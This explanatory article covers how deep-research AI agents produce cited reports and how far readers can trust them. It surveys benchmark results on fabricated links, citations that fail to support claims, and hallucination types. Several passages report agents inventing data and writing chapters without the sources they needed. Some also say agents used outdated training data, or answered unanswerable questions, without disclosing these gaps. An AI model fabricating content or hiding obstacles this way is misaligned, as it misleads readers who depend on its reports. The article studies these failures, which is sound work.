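# User trust in citations and long reports from web-research AI agents

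## What are web-research agents, and what are their citations for?

A web-research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads web pages over many steps and writes a cited report. Companies usually call this "deep research". The agent is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text, and the model can also use a search engine and open pages. The user types a question and some minutes later gets a structured report with inline citations, which are links or numbers beside particular claims that point to sources.

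By late 2026 the main consumer chatbots all have such a mode. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) covers four of them. The mode is called Deep Research in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Research in Anthropic's Claude and the search company Perplexity's chatbot. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes two versions that Google offers developers: a faster agent for interactive use and a slower, more exhaustive one for jobs that can run overnight. The French company Mistral also has a version, which is moving from the chat tab into the company's Work product, according to Mistral's *Deep Research*.

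It is easy to confuse these reports with two older kinds of answer. A chatbot answering from memory generates its text and any references from patterns learned in training, without looking anything up. A search summary relies on a brief lookup, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches the passages most similar to the question and writes from those. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* recommends search for quick facts, where a short summary with links is enough, and deep research when the user wants many sources read and analyzed. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), contrasts the fixed, single-step workflow of standard retrieval with the flexible workflow of deep research, in which early findings shape later searches.

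### How an agent arrives at a cited sentence

Suppose a transport officer asks a web-research agent what happens to bus ridership when a city stops charging fares. The report she receives includes the sentence "Bus trips in Eastmere rose 31 percent in the first year after the city abolished fares." Eastmere and its figures are fictional. The city abolished fares in January 2023. Trips rose 12 percent that year, and by 2024 they were 31 percent above the 2022 level. The report mistakes the two-year increase for the first-year increase, an error that could occur without any step going badly wrong.

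The agent starts with a plan. ChatGPT shows it to the user, who can change it before the research begins. Some parts of the question depend on others, since the agent has to find out which cities abolished fares before it can look up their ridership. Shi and colleagues call this sequential planning. They distinguish it from parallel planning, where the agent writes all the sub-questions at once, and tree-based planning, where it explores several branches and prunes them. Once the agent knows the cities, it can still research them in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a system in which a lead agent hands tasks to subagents. These are other model instances that search at the same time, each with its own working context. Anthropic's instructions allot one agent and three to ten tool calls to a simple fact, and more than ten subagents to complex research.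 In the officer's case, one subagent gets the task "find first-year ridership effects in cities that abolished fares".

That subagent sends queries, looks through the results and chooses which pages to open. For Eastmere, it finds the council's annual transport report and an article in the local newspaper, and it reads the report first.

The agent then condenses what it has read into notes, because a model can take in only so much text at once and can't carry hundreds of pages through to the end. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes one such pipeline. "Reader" agents extract snippets from documents, an "aggregator" merges the snippets into a mini-report for each task, and an "orchestrator" either issues more tasks or calls a "writer" to compose the final text from the mini-reports. Notes can lose details along the way. In the council's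 report, trips rose 31 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the agent's note reads "Eastmere: trips +31% after fares abolished". The note contains nothing false, but it omits the period.

The writer now has a figure with no time period attached and a plan with a question about first years, and it drafts the sentence above. Whether it could have caught the mistake depends on the material it had. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of where such mistakes arise, lists three things the writer in its setting may draw on: the plan, one-page research notes, and a registry of web addresses that the subagents verified. The list does not include the full pages, so a sentence can reflect the notes fairly and still misreport the page.

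The last step is citation, which systems handle differently. Câmara and colleagues tag every snippet with an identifier derived from its page's address, the aggregator preserves the tags, and the writer turns them into a reference list. Anthropic instead passes the finished report and the documents to a separate citation agent, which looks for places that need citations. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, distinguish generation-time citation, which produces citations along with the answer, from post-hoc citation, which adds or verifies them after drafting.

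For Eastmere, the choice can affect which source is cited. Tags would lead back to the council's report, where the 31 percent came from. A later search for a matching page might instead find the newspaper article if the reporter had made the same mistake about the period. The article would support the sentence, but the officer would wrongly take it for the claim's origin and so misunderstand how the agent's report was produced. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses "post-rationalization" for a closely related problem, in which a model answers from memory and then finds a document that seems to fit.

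### Four tests of a citation

We can ask four separate questions about the officer's sentence and its link: does the page exist, is it on the topic, does it support the claim, and is the claim true? The first four rows of the table keep the same sentence and change only the link. The last row corrects the sentence.

| Where the link leads | Page exists | On topic | Supports the claim | Claim is true |
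|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible address on the council's site that never existed | No | – | – | No |
| The council's page on parking permits | Yes | No | No | No |
| The council's annual transport report (31 percent over two years) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The newspaper article ("31 percent in the first year") | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The annual report, with the sentence corrected to 12 percent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

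Researchers who grade these systems classify the first three in much the same way. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) sorts citation errors into invalid links, irrelevant links and unsupported claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) arranges three similar checks in order of difficulty.

A dead link doesn't show whether the cited page ever existed. The page may have gone offline since the agent read it, or the agent may have fabricated the citation. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call a dead link stale if the archive holds a copy of the page and hallucinated if it doesn't. The archive has gaps, so a missing copy is good evidence of fabrication but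 not proof.

Checking whether a page is on the right topic takes little reading. For this step, Wang and colleagues' automated checker uses only the opening of the page, such as its title or first few hundred tokens (words or fragments of words), and it stops there if the subject is plainly wrong.

Support is far more demanding, because every part of the sentence counts. The citation-checking instructions in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a work on training research agents, call for splitting a claim into its material propositions, with numbers, dates and qualifiers kept intact. Neither topic overlap nor plausible inference counts as support. By this method, the Eastmere sentence makes four claims: fares ended, trips then rose, the rise was 31 percent, and it took one year. The council's report supports all but the last. *Dr.Credit* would give such a citation partial credit, while Onweller and colleagues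 score support as all or nothing, so a fact the page contradicts or leaves out earns a zero. Graders using these two methods could therefore report quite different support rates for the same links.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, so reading the cited page can't settle it. Graders often deliberately set truth aside. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tells its human raters to ignore whether the source document is correct or trustworthy and to judge only whether the answer represents it accurately. Despite its name, the "Fact Check" used by Onweller and colleagues also tests support, because it compares the claim with the cited page. The newspaper article would pass this check. A true claim can also have a worthless citation, as it would if the sentence gave the correct 12 percent but carried a fabricated link.

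"Hallucination" here means content that the agent presents as fact, or as found in a source, but that is neither true nor supported by the agent's sources. "31 percent in the first year" is a hallucination if the agent has only the council's report as a source, but not if it has faithfully copied the newspaper's mistake. This is one reason to treat hallucination as only one of several ways these agents fail. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a claim as hallucinated when it is absent from the sources cited for it, which would include some true claims.

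### What the reader does with the sentence

Everything so far concerns the text. The officer may believe the sentence or not, and may use it or not, and these come apart.

Trust is her stated belief that the report, or the system behind it, is accurate and dependable. A researcher would measure it by asking her to rate it, perhaps from one to seven. Reliance is acting on what the report says. If she copies the 31 percent into a budget memo, she relies on it, and because the figure is wrong for the first year, she over-relies. She might do that with little trust because the memo is due tonight, or she might trust the report completely and never use it. So researchers can't use a questionnaire about trust to determine what people will act on.

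Readers would ideally have calibrated trust, which is higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, in proportion to their accuracy; more trust is not good or bad in itself. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, of which 16 are true and 4 are false. One reader is 80 percent confident in every claim. Another is 95 percent confident in each true claim and 20 percent confident in each false one. Both average 80 percent, which matches the share of true claims, but only the second reader can tell which claims to leave out when using the report. A feature that raised confidence in all 20 claims equally would increase trust without helping readers distinguish true claims from false ones.

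Exposure to a false claim is different from acceptance of it. A reader is exposed when the claim appears in the text she sees, and she accepts it if she believes it after reading and any checking she does. The officer is exposed to the Eastmere error as soon as she reads the sentence, but she doesn't accept it if she opens the council's report and finds the two-year period.

Citations could affect both stages, possibly in opposite directions. Having to find a source for each claim might lead an agent to drop some false ones, which lowers exposure. The links might help readers catch errors, or might make the remaining errors more believable. Suppose a report without citations contains 10 false claims and its readers accept half of them, leaving each reader with 5 false beliefs on average. If a cited version contains only 6 false claims but readers accept 90 percent of them, the average is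 5.4. The cited version is more accurate, but its readers end up with slightly more false beliefs. A study would have to measure both exposure and trust to find out whether this happens.

### Checking and signaling

A citation can let the officer check a claim by taking her to where the evidence should be. It can also signal that the claim has already been checked, even if she never clicks the link.

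The companies' own pages present citations both as a way to check claims and as a reason to trust them. OpenAI's help page says the links are there "so you can verify the information", while OpenAI's *ChatGPT for research* (2026) recommends reports with citations as "easier to trust and easier to share". Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* combines the two: "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings". But a claim can be easy to check without anyone having checked it. OpenAI's user guide *Deep research* (2025) is more careful on this point and tells users to review the underlying sources before relying on a report.

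A scholar who invents a footnote risks exposure and a damaged reputation, so readers have some reason to trust even a footnote that nobody looks up. An agent doesn't face that risk, so how far readers can trust its link depends on what the system did before attaching it. One system may have reopened the page and compared it with the sentence, while another may have matched a few words, and the two links look the same on the screen. *ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (2023) raised this worry about an earlier generation of chatbots. Their false references could include top journals, well-known scientists and realistic document identifiers, and users might not verify a reference because it looked credible.

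Each test takes more work than the one before. Opening the link immediately shows whether the page exists, and the heading usually shows whether it is on topic. To test support, the officer has to find one figure in a long annual report and notice which years it covers. To test truth, she may need a second source, which the citation doesn't supply. If she closes the tab after seeing the council's logo above a chapter on buses, she has run only the two tests that the Eastmere citation passes.

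## Is hallucination the main way these agents fail?

Invented content is the largest single category in the broadest count of these agents' failures, but it makes up only about a fifth of the total. That doesn't settle the question, because "hallucination can" cover much more than invention, and graders can classify the same error differently. A grader who reads only the officer's report would call "31 percent in the first year" a hallucination, while one who also reads the agent's notes might trace the error to the summary that left out the period and classify it as lost information.

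### A count of 14 failures

The count comes from *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO. Seven experts added explicit demands about length, scope and format to an existing set of 100 research questions, and the team named the result FINDER. The team then analyzed about 1,000 reports by commercial and open-source agents. Language models labeled what had gone wrong in each run, and human experts annotated samples and refined the definitions over several rounds until 14 categories of failure remained.

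| Failure | Stage | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Invents methods, data or cases | Writing | 19.0% |
| Gathers too little outside information | Retrieval | 16.3% |
| Analyzes the problem only superficially | Reasoning | 11.1% |
| Departs from the expected style or format | Writing | 10.7% |
| Misunderstands the request | Reasoning | 10.6% |
| Skips the checking of sources or data | Retrieval | 8.7% |
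| Sticks to a plan that no longer works | Reasoning | 5.6% |
| Draws vague or overconfident conclusions | Writing | 4.3% |
| Fails to reconcile its sources | Retrieval | 2.9% |
| Presents evidence without regard to its reliability | Retrieval | 2.9% |
| Pads the text | Writing | 2.5% |
| Overlooks key information in what it found | Retrieval | 2.3% |
| Organizes the report badly | Writing | 2.3% |
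| Covers only part of the problem | Reasoning | 0.9% |

Fabrication (the first row) is the most common failure, but poor retrieval (the second row) is less than three points behind. The Decoder's press report on the study, *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, put fabrication in its headline. In one of its examples, a system claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2 percent a year over 20 years, although no such data is public. The OPPO team also found that poor retrieval correlates with confident fabrication, so an agent that finds too little may make up the rest.

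This happened when Perplexity's agent was asked to review 20 years of work on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from bibliographic databases. The agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters, could not get into the databases, and wrote the chapters anyway from material it generated itself. The team classified the failure as sticking to a plan that no longer works, which fairly describes the cause, but the reader of the report received invented content. If the team had sorted failures by what the reports contained, the count in the first row would presumably be higher.

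There are other reasons to treat the 19 percent with caution. The team checked its grading model against human experts on reports from two open-source agents and found good agreement (0.82 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But that check covered the three stages, so the 39 percent for writing as a whole is more reliable than the figure for any one row. The shares also combine results from very different systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 90 out of 100 for avoiding failures in the writing stage, while Kimi K2 scored 20. The team's name for the first row, "strategic content fabrication", also suggests a motive, which nobody can determine from a report.

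An earlier benchmark, *Mind2Web 2*, gives the claim more support. Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 23 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system they tested, and at least 50 percent for the others. They thought these were underestimates because they counted only two types of error as hallucination.

### Auditing the path from plan to report

Neither study shows where in the process a false claim first appears. To find out, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called DeepHalluBench, described in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* They treat research as a loop in which the agent plans, an outside search engine returns pages, and the agent summarizes them, with the final report as the last summary. They split the user's question into separate restrictions, the plans into single actions and the summaries into single claims, and check each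 piece. The current version of the paper sorts errors into four types, propagation, intent, noise-induced and grounding (PING), while the first version, from January 2026, sorted them differently.

Grounding hallucination, in which the agent writes a claim that its sources don't support, is closest to the everyday meaning of the word. The checker first looks at the pages cited for the claim. If they don't support it, the checker searches everything else the agent retrieved. If it finds support there, the error is a misattribution; otherwise, it is a fabrication. The Eastmere sentence would be a misattribution if the agent had also retrieved the mistaken newspaper article, and a fabrication if it had not.

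Intent hallucination is a planning failure. The agent may neglect a restriction in the request. For example, the officer asks about the first year after fares ended, but the agent never searches for anything about timing. The agent may also stray from the request, for instance by researching train fares. Every sentence in the resulting report could still be true and well cited.

Noise-induced hallucination means that the agent retrieved useful evidence and then made too little use of it. Suppose the search returns the council's year-by-year table along with a dozen news stories, and the agent writes from the stories alone. To score this, Zhan and colleagues group similar passages into clusters and rank the clusters by relevance to the question. Each cluster the agent ignores earns a penalty:

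penalty = (size of the cluster × number of lower-ranked clusters the agent used) ÷ rank of the cluster

If the agent skips a three-passage cluster that ranks first and uses four less relevant clusters, the penalty is 3 × 4 ÷ 1 = 12. If the skipped cluster ranks sixth and the agent still uses four lower-ranked ones, the penalty is 3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 2. The final score is the sum of the penalties divided by an estimate of the worst possible sum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

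Propagation hallucination occurs when a later action builds on an earlier false claim. For example, an agent might wrongly note a "first-year rise of 31 percent" and then search for the causes of Eastmere's first-year surge. The search would be sensible if the note were correct.

Zhan and colleagues tested five commercial agents and an open-source agent from Salesforce. Commercial agents don't provide full logs, so the team reconstructed their steps from what each website shows users. The claim checker was right on 95 percent of items in a standard test built from Wikipedia and 87 percent in one built from scientific abstracts. Two annotators also reviewed 20 full runs, about 8,800 pieces, to correct the rest of the procedure.

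| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score (0–1) | Deviating actions | Neglected restrictions | Actions built on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
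| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

(Grok's website doesn't show its planning.)

The columns are shares of different things (claims, actions and restrictions), and the noise score is a fraction of a worst case. A noise score of 0.28 is therefore not "more" than 11 percent of claims, and the largest number in a row does not identify the main failure. Zhan and colleagues warn against adding the types together for the same reason. The numbers also don't describe an ordinary user's experience, because the team chose 75 of its 100 questions on the grounds that two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer.

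It is safer to compare the agents on one measure at a time. Fabrication varies little, from 10 to 15 percent of claims, while neglected restrictions range from 4 to 28 percent and the noise score varies almost fivefold. So these agents differ much more in how well they cover the question and use what they find than in how often they fabricate claims. Their ranking also depends on the measure. OpenAI's agent fabricated more than most but covered the user's restrictions best, while the Salesforce agent fabricated comparatively little but neglected the most restrictions.

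The study's best evidence for the original claim comes from the 50 questions with short, checkable outcomes. For wrong answers, the team used a language model to find the earliest step that made the run fail. For most agents, that step was a fabrication in an intermediate summary. When a run contained no detectable error but found nothing, the Salesforce agent tended to say so, while the commercial agents often produced an answer anyway. Of the 25 unanswerable questions, Gemini recognized none, OpenAI's agent 7, Qwen 18 and Salesforce 20. But Qwen and Salesforce answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly, so their caution was of limited use.

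The team names error propagation as a leading cause of failure, although the table shows it in under 2 percent of actions. These findings are compatible because the table counts only planned actions that rest on an error, while the causal analysis also includes false claims that lead to further false claims. In Gemini's and OpenAI's runs, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run.

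### Which step introduces the error

DeepHalluBench locates errors by stage. When an agent has several subagents, a developer would also want to know which one to fix. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, by Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, describes a method that compares each subagent's output only with the input that subagent received. Under this method, a writing subagent that faithfully copies incorrect notes it was given is not at fault.

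The procedure traces an error back from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support. It first checks whether the work of the subagent that wrote the sentence matches that subagent's input. If it does, the procedure finds the passages the sentence came from and checks the subagent that wrote them. It repeats this until it finds a mismatch or reaches an original web page. Each mismatch gets one of four labels. It is labeled a hallucination if the input doesn't support the sentence. The other three labels are for citation errors: the subagent relied on uncited material, dropped the citations altogether, or kept too few of them.

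Hirsch and colleagues ran this on 20 questions with three open-source systems. In each, an orchestrator directs the others and finishes the report.

| System | Where errors in the final report arose | Share that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

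In two of the three systems, hallucinations are a minority even among sentences that fail a citation check. Most of their failures are clerical. For instance, MS-Agent sometimes cited internal codes for its own notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit instead often fails by attaching an invented, precise statistic to a source that doesn't contain it. It runs entirely on one small model, while the other two use much stronger models for their orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model explains the difference, though they didn't test this by swapping models within a system.

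The orchestrator's large shares may hide errors made earlier, because the procedure works backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher subagent invents a claim and the orchestrator repeats it but drops the link, the procedure records a missing citation at the orchestrator and never reaches the invention. The rates for each subagent alone suggest that there are many earlier errors to miss. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 71 percent of its sampled sentences, against 31 percent for the orchestrator. The procedure's verdicts also matched those of human annotators on only 76 percent of 50 sentences.

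Errors that reach the final report can become harder to spot along the way. In one AI-Q run, a researcher subagent made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer recommendation and kept the link. A reader could have tested the invented commands in a minute, but the vaguer recommendation leaves much less to test.

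Subagents that summarize one page at a time had mistake rates between 1 and 15 percent, compared with 62 percent for AI-Q's summaries of several pages at once. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the researchers' notes with raw excerpts from the cited pages, the share of claims with supporting citations rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent. Each of those figures has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain could be partly luck. Still, we would expect a gain if notes lose information, as the Eastmere note did when it left out the two-year period.

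### Failures without invention

An agent can also fail without writing anything false, by drifting from the user's goal or constraints. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared drift with hallucination in two research agents, using 100 tasks for each and GPT-5 as the judge. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted in 51 runs and hallucinated in 25, with both failures occurring in 20 runs. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, hallucinated in 80 runs and drifted in 7. Hallucination was therefore the more common of the two failures in only one agent. Because the agents differ in both software and model, the comparison can't show which of these explains the difference.

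Yu and colleagues also studied search agents, which look for one short answer instead of writing a report. In one test, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too soon on 75 of 100 questions. In another, poor search queries held back MiroThinker, an open model, on 47 of 100. Hallucination doesn't appear in these results because the list of possible errors for search agents didn't include it. *Lost in the Maze* (2025) found similar problems in open-source search agents, which failed on more than half of the questions in a hard test, mostly because they filled up their working memory, used up their allowance of tool calls or stopped too early. Applying these results to long reports takes some guesswork. A search agent that stops early gives a wrong answer or none, but a research agent that stops early can still produce a full-length report that covers, for example, only two of the six cities it should.

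Besides hallucination, the most serious failure is probably missing material. In one of the OPPO team's examples, an agent asked to review research from 2016 to 2025 on genes that move between species cited mostly work from 2015 or earlier. On one task in *AlphaEval* (2026), which tested agents on reports about recent AI developments, no model found all three required papers. Sometimes the agent can't read a source. FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research* noted that Claude's research mode couldn't read PDF files in May 2025, and a council's annual report is very likely to be a PDF. In other cases the agent may hardly search. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, agents solved many questions in an older test within a few steps, which suggests they recalled an answer and quickly confirmed it. They needed far more rounds of searching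 on time-sensitive questions.

Weak planning often causes the gaps. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes commercial agents that gave up too early and others that kept repeating the same useless action. Forgetting is harder to measure. FutureSearch's own benchmark, introduced in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse and colleagues, 2025), scores the agents' logs separately for hallucination, tool use and forgetting, so a lost finding doesn't count as an invented one. Zhan and colleagues found something close to forgetting when they looked at which passages the agents used. The agents drew mostly on pages from early in a run, even when later pages were better.

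The same analysis suggests one way that reports become one-sided. Among the most relevant clusters of passages, the agents ignored 84 percent of the small ones and 74 percent of the large ones. Information that many pages repeat therefore has an advantage over information that only one page contains, even when both are equally relevant. If ten websites repeat Eastmere's 31 percent and only the council's table gives the 12 percent, the table is at a disadvantage. *AlphaEval* attributes about a tenth of failures to a preference for good news. On a task about failed AI startups, no model mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case. (DeepTRACE, an audit of commercial systems, measures one-sidedness directly.)

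A poor choice of source can be just as hard to notice. When asked to estimate the size of the market for a part that trains use to draw current, Gemini's agent assumed that operators replace the part about six times a year. It took this figure from a 2017 industry report, and the OPPO team classifies the case as a failure to handle information properly. A check could confirm that the cited report supports the figure, and the market estimate could still be unreliable.

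### Counting errors and weighing harm

In the OPPO figures, hallucination can be either a minority problem or the main one, depending on how it is defined. Invented content alone accounts for 19 percent of failures. Adding unchecked and unreconciled claims raises the share to about 31 percent. The PING scheme also covers misread requests and overlooked evidence, which brings the share to about 43 percent. Including reports that relied on the model's memory because it gathered too little from outside would raise it to about 60 percent. These sums are rough because the OPPO and PING categories don't line up exactly.

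The wider definition is useful to developers who want to prevent false claims, because some false claims start in planning. For readers, it blurs the distinction between a report that misleads them and one that plainly doesn't answer the question. If the officer asked about first-year ridership and the report discusses only train fares, she can see that it has failed. One agent in the OPPO study was asked to rank the top ten research groups in quantum networking and instead explained how one might make such a ranking. It failed the task completely, but its answer would not mislead anyone about which groups are best.

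So frequency is a poor guide to harm. The failures that matter most to readers are those they can't see, such as invented content with a plausible link. By this standard, narrowly defined hallucination deserves more weight than its 19 percent suggests, and so do some failures that involve no false statement. A suspicious reader can follow the link for an invented figure and find that the source doesn't contain it, but checking every citation in the report would not reveal that the sale of Robin AI was missing. None of these studies measured what readers came to believe, so they can't confirm this ranking by harm.

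Research agents sometimes leave out the obstacles they ran into, even though these would be easy to report. Perplexity's agent wrote its 11 chapters without the databases they required. In *AlphaEval*, roughly 30 percent of failures occurred when a search returned nothing current and the model used old information from its training without warning that it might be out of date.

Undisclosed gaps in a report matter because readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Suppose the officer's agent looks into six cities, fails to open the documents for two of them, and writes about the other four, where ridership rose. Each sentence is true and each link supports its claim. She will reasonably conclude that ridership rises wherever cities end fares, because a long search that cites dozens of pages seems to have found no exception. If the agent had named the two cities whose documents it couldn't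 open, she would know that the evidence was incomplete and which cities to look up herself.

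## How often do the cited pages support the claims?

The links in AI research reports usually lead to real pages on the right topic, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. Onweller and colleagues compared 14 models in 2026 and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Only 39 to 77 percent of the leading models' citations passed. The Eastmere citation is a common kind of failure, since it leads to a real council report that gives a different period from the one claimed.

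### Whether the page exists

Rao and colleagues used a program to request every link in ten AI systems' answers to 100 research questions. They counted a link as dead if the server didn't respond or returned an error, except for the error code that sites use to block automated requests, because those pages are usually live. They then used the Wayback Machine to separate stale links from fabricated ones.

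| System | Type | Dead links | Fabricated links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Research agent | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Research agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search-enabled model | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Search-enabled model | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o | Search-enabled model | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Search-enabled model | 8.7% | 8.7% |
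| GPT-4.1 mini | Search-enabled model | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Search-enabled model | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Search-enabled model | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Search-enabled model | 7.8% | 3.0% |

(Both columns are shares of all links, so the difference between them is the share of stale links.)

The two research agents together fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for the eight search-enabled models. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that agent's rate. Gemini's agent fabricated links nearly three times as often as Google's ordinary search-enabled models, while OpenAI's agent did so less often than any of OpenAI's four search-enabled models. These data therefore don't show that research agents in general fabricate more links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's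 agent may cite only addresses it has visited, but they couldn't inspect the system to check.

The agents produce far more links than the search-enabled models, which averaged between 3 and 24 per question. Gemini's agent averaged 113 and OpenAI's averaged 41. At the rates in the table, a typical report from Gemini's agent contained about 15 fabricated links, and a typical report from OpenAI's contained one or two.

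Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive could also make the rates too high. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses their method but treats dead links without an archived copy as only likely fabrications.

### Whether the page is relevant and supports the claim

To compare models fairly, Onweller and colleagues ran all 14 in a research agent of their own, on questions from two public benchmarks. A program split each report into pairs of a sentence and a link, and then fetched the linked page. One AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, using up to 5,000 characters of the page. Another compared the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. These are the results for the 11 leading models:

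| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
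| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The three open-source models often failed to produce a cited report, and the weakest of them had a support rate of 24 percent.

In the table, link quality and relevance barely predict whether citations support their claims. GPT-5.4 ranks first for links and second for relevance, yet fewer than half of its citations support their claims. A reader who opens a few links and finds sensible pages has therefore learned very little about whether the report's figures are right.

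Two scoring rules probably make the support rates lower than a human reader would find. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to every unlinked sentence before it in that passage. If the officer's report opens a paragraph with a sentence of background and ends it with a link to the council's report, the background sentence fails unless the council's report supports it too. The judge also checks only one link at a time. When a sentence combines two facts and cites a different page for each, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations can fail.

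The comparison may also rest on about 30 questions per model, not the 130 that Onweller and colleagues report using. The shares of questions on which the models produced a cited report (83.3, 93.3 and 96.7 percent, for example) are all multiples of one thirtieth and can't come from 130 attempts. With so few questions, differences of a few points between models mean little, but the gap between relevance and support is much too large and consistent to be chance.

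### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether how often cited pages support the claims depends on how much an agent searches. They varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, that each of two models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
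| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rate at which cited pages supported the claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the rates of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, because the more pages a model has read, the harder it is to track which page contained which fact.

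Because the researchers set the limit themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a comparison between models that happen to search more or less. It suggests that raising the limit lowers support, but the number of pages read may not be the reason. With two calls, an agent can perhaps run one search and open one page, and it will write a few claims that stay close to that page. With 150 calls, it has much more to report, so it may write more claims, make them more specific, and work from more heavily condensed notes. Any of these changes could lower support.

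Overload also doesn't explain the shape of GPT-5.4's decline very well. The model lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, when it had little material to mix up, and only 9 more between 10 and 100. In the main comparison, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent, higher than any of its scores in this test with 10 or more calls. Either the choice of questions matters a good deal or the samples were small. They may have been small, because Claude Opus 4.6's scores at 50 calls, 98.0 percent for working links and 61.2 percent for support, are what 48 and 30 citations out of 49 would give, and GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent at two calls is 11 out of 14. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but if the samples were this small, a single bad report could move a score by several points.

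Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested one of the other explanations. He gave a small model running on a laptop 63 research tasks and varied how much of each source it could see while writing. Raising the limit from 400 to 1,500 characters per source increased support from 45 to 58 percent when the agent found its own papers, and from 37 to 58 percent when he gave it the correct ones. The model also made more claims, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer, safer ones. If deep searches leave an agent with less text from each page, that would lower support, and a developer could fix the problem without cutting back on searching. The model is far weaker than GPT-5.4, so this is only a candidate explanation for commercial agents. It fits the finding by Hirsch and colleagues that agents cited somewhat better when they wrote from raw excerpts instead of notes.

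A report with a lower support rate can still contain more good information. If a report has 10 citations and 80 percent support the claims they're attached to, 8 are good and 2 are bad. If a report has 100 citations and 58 percent support, 58 are good and 42 are bad. A reader would learn more from the second report if she could tell the good citations from the bad ones.

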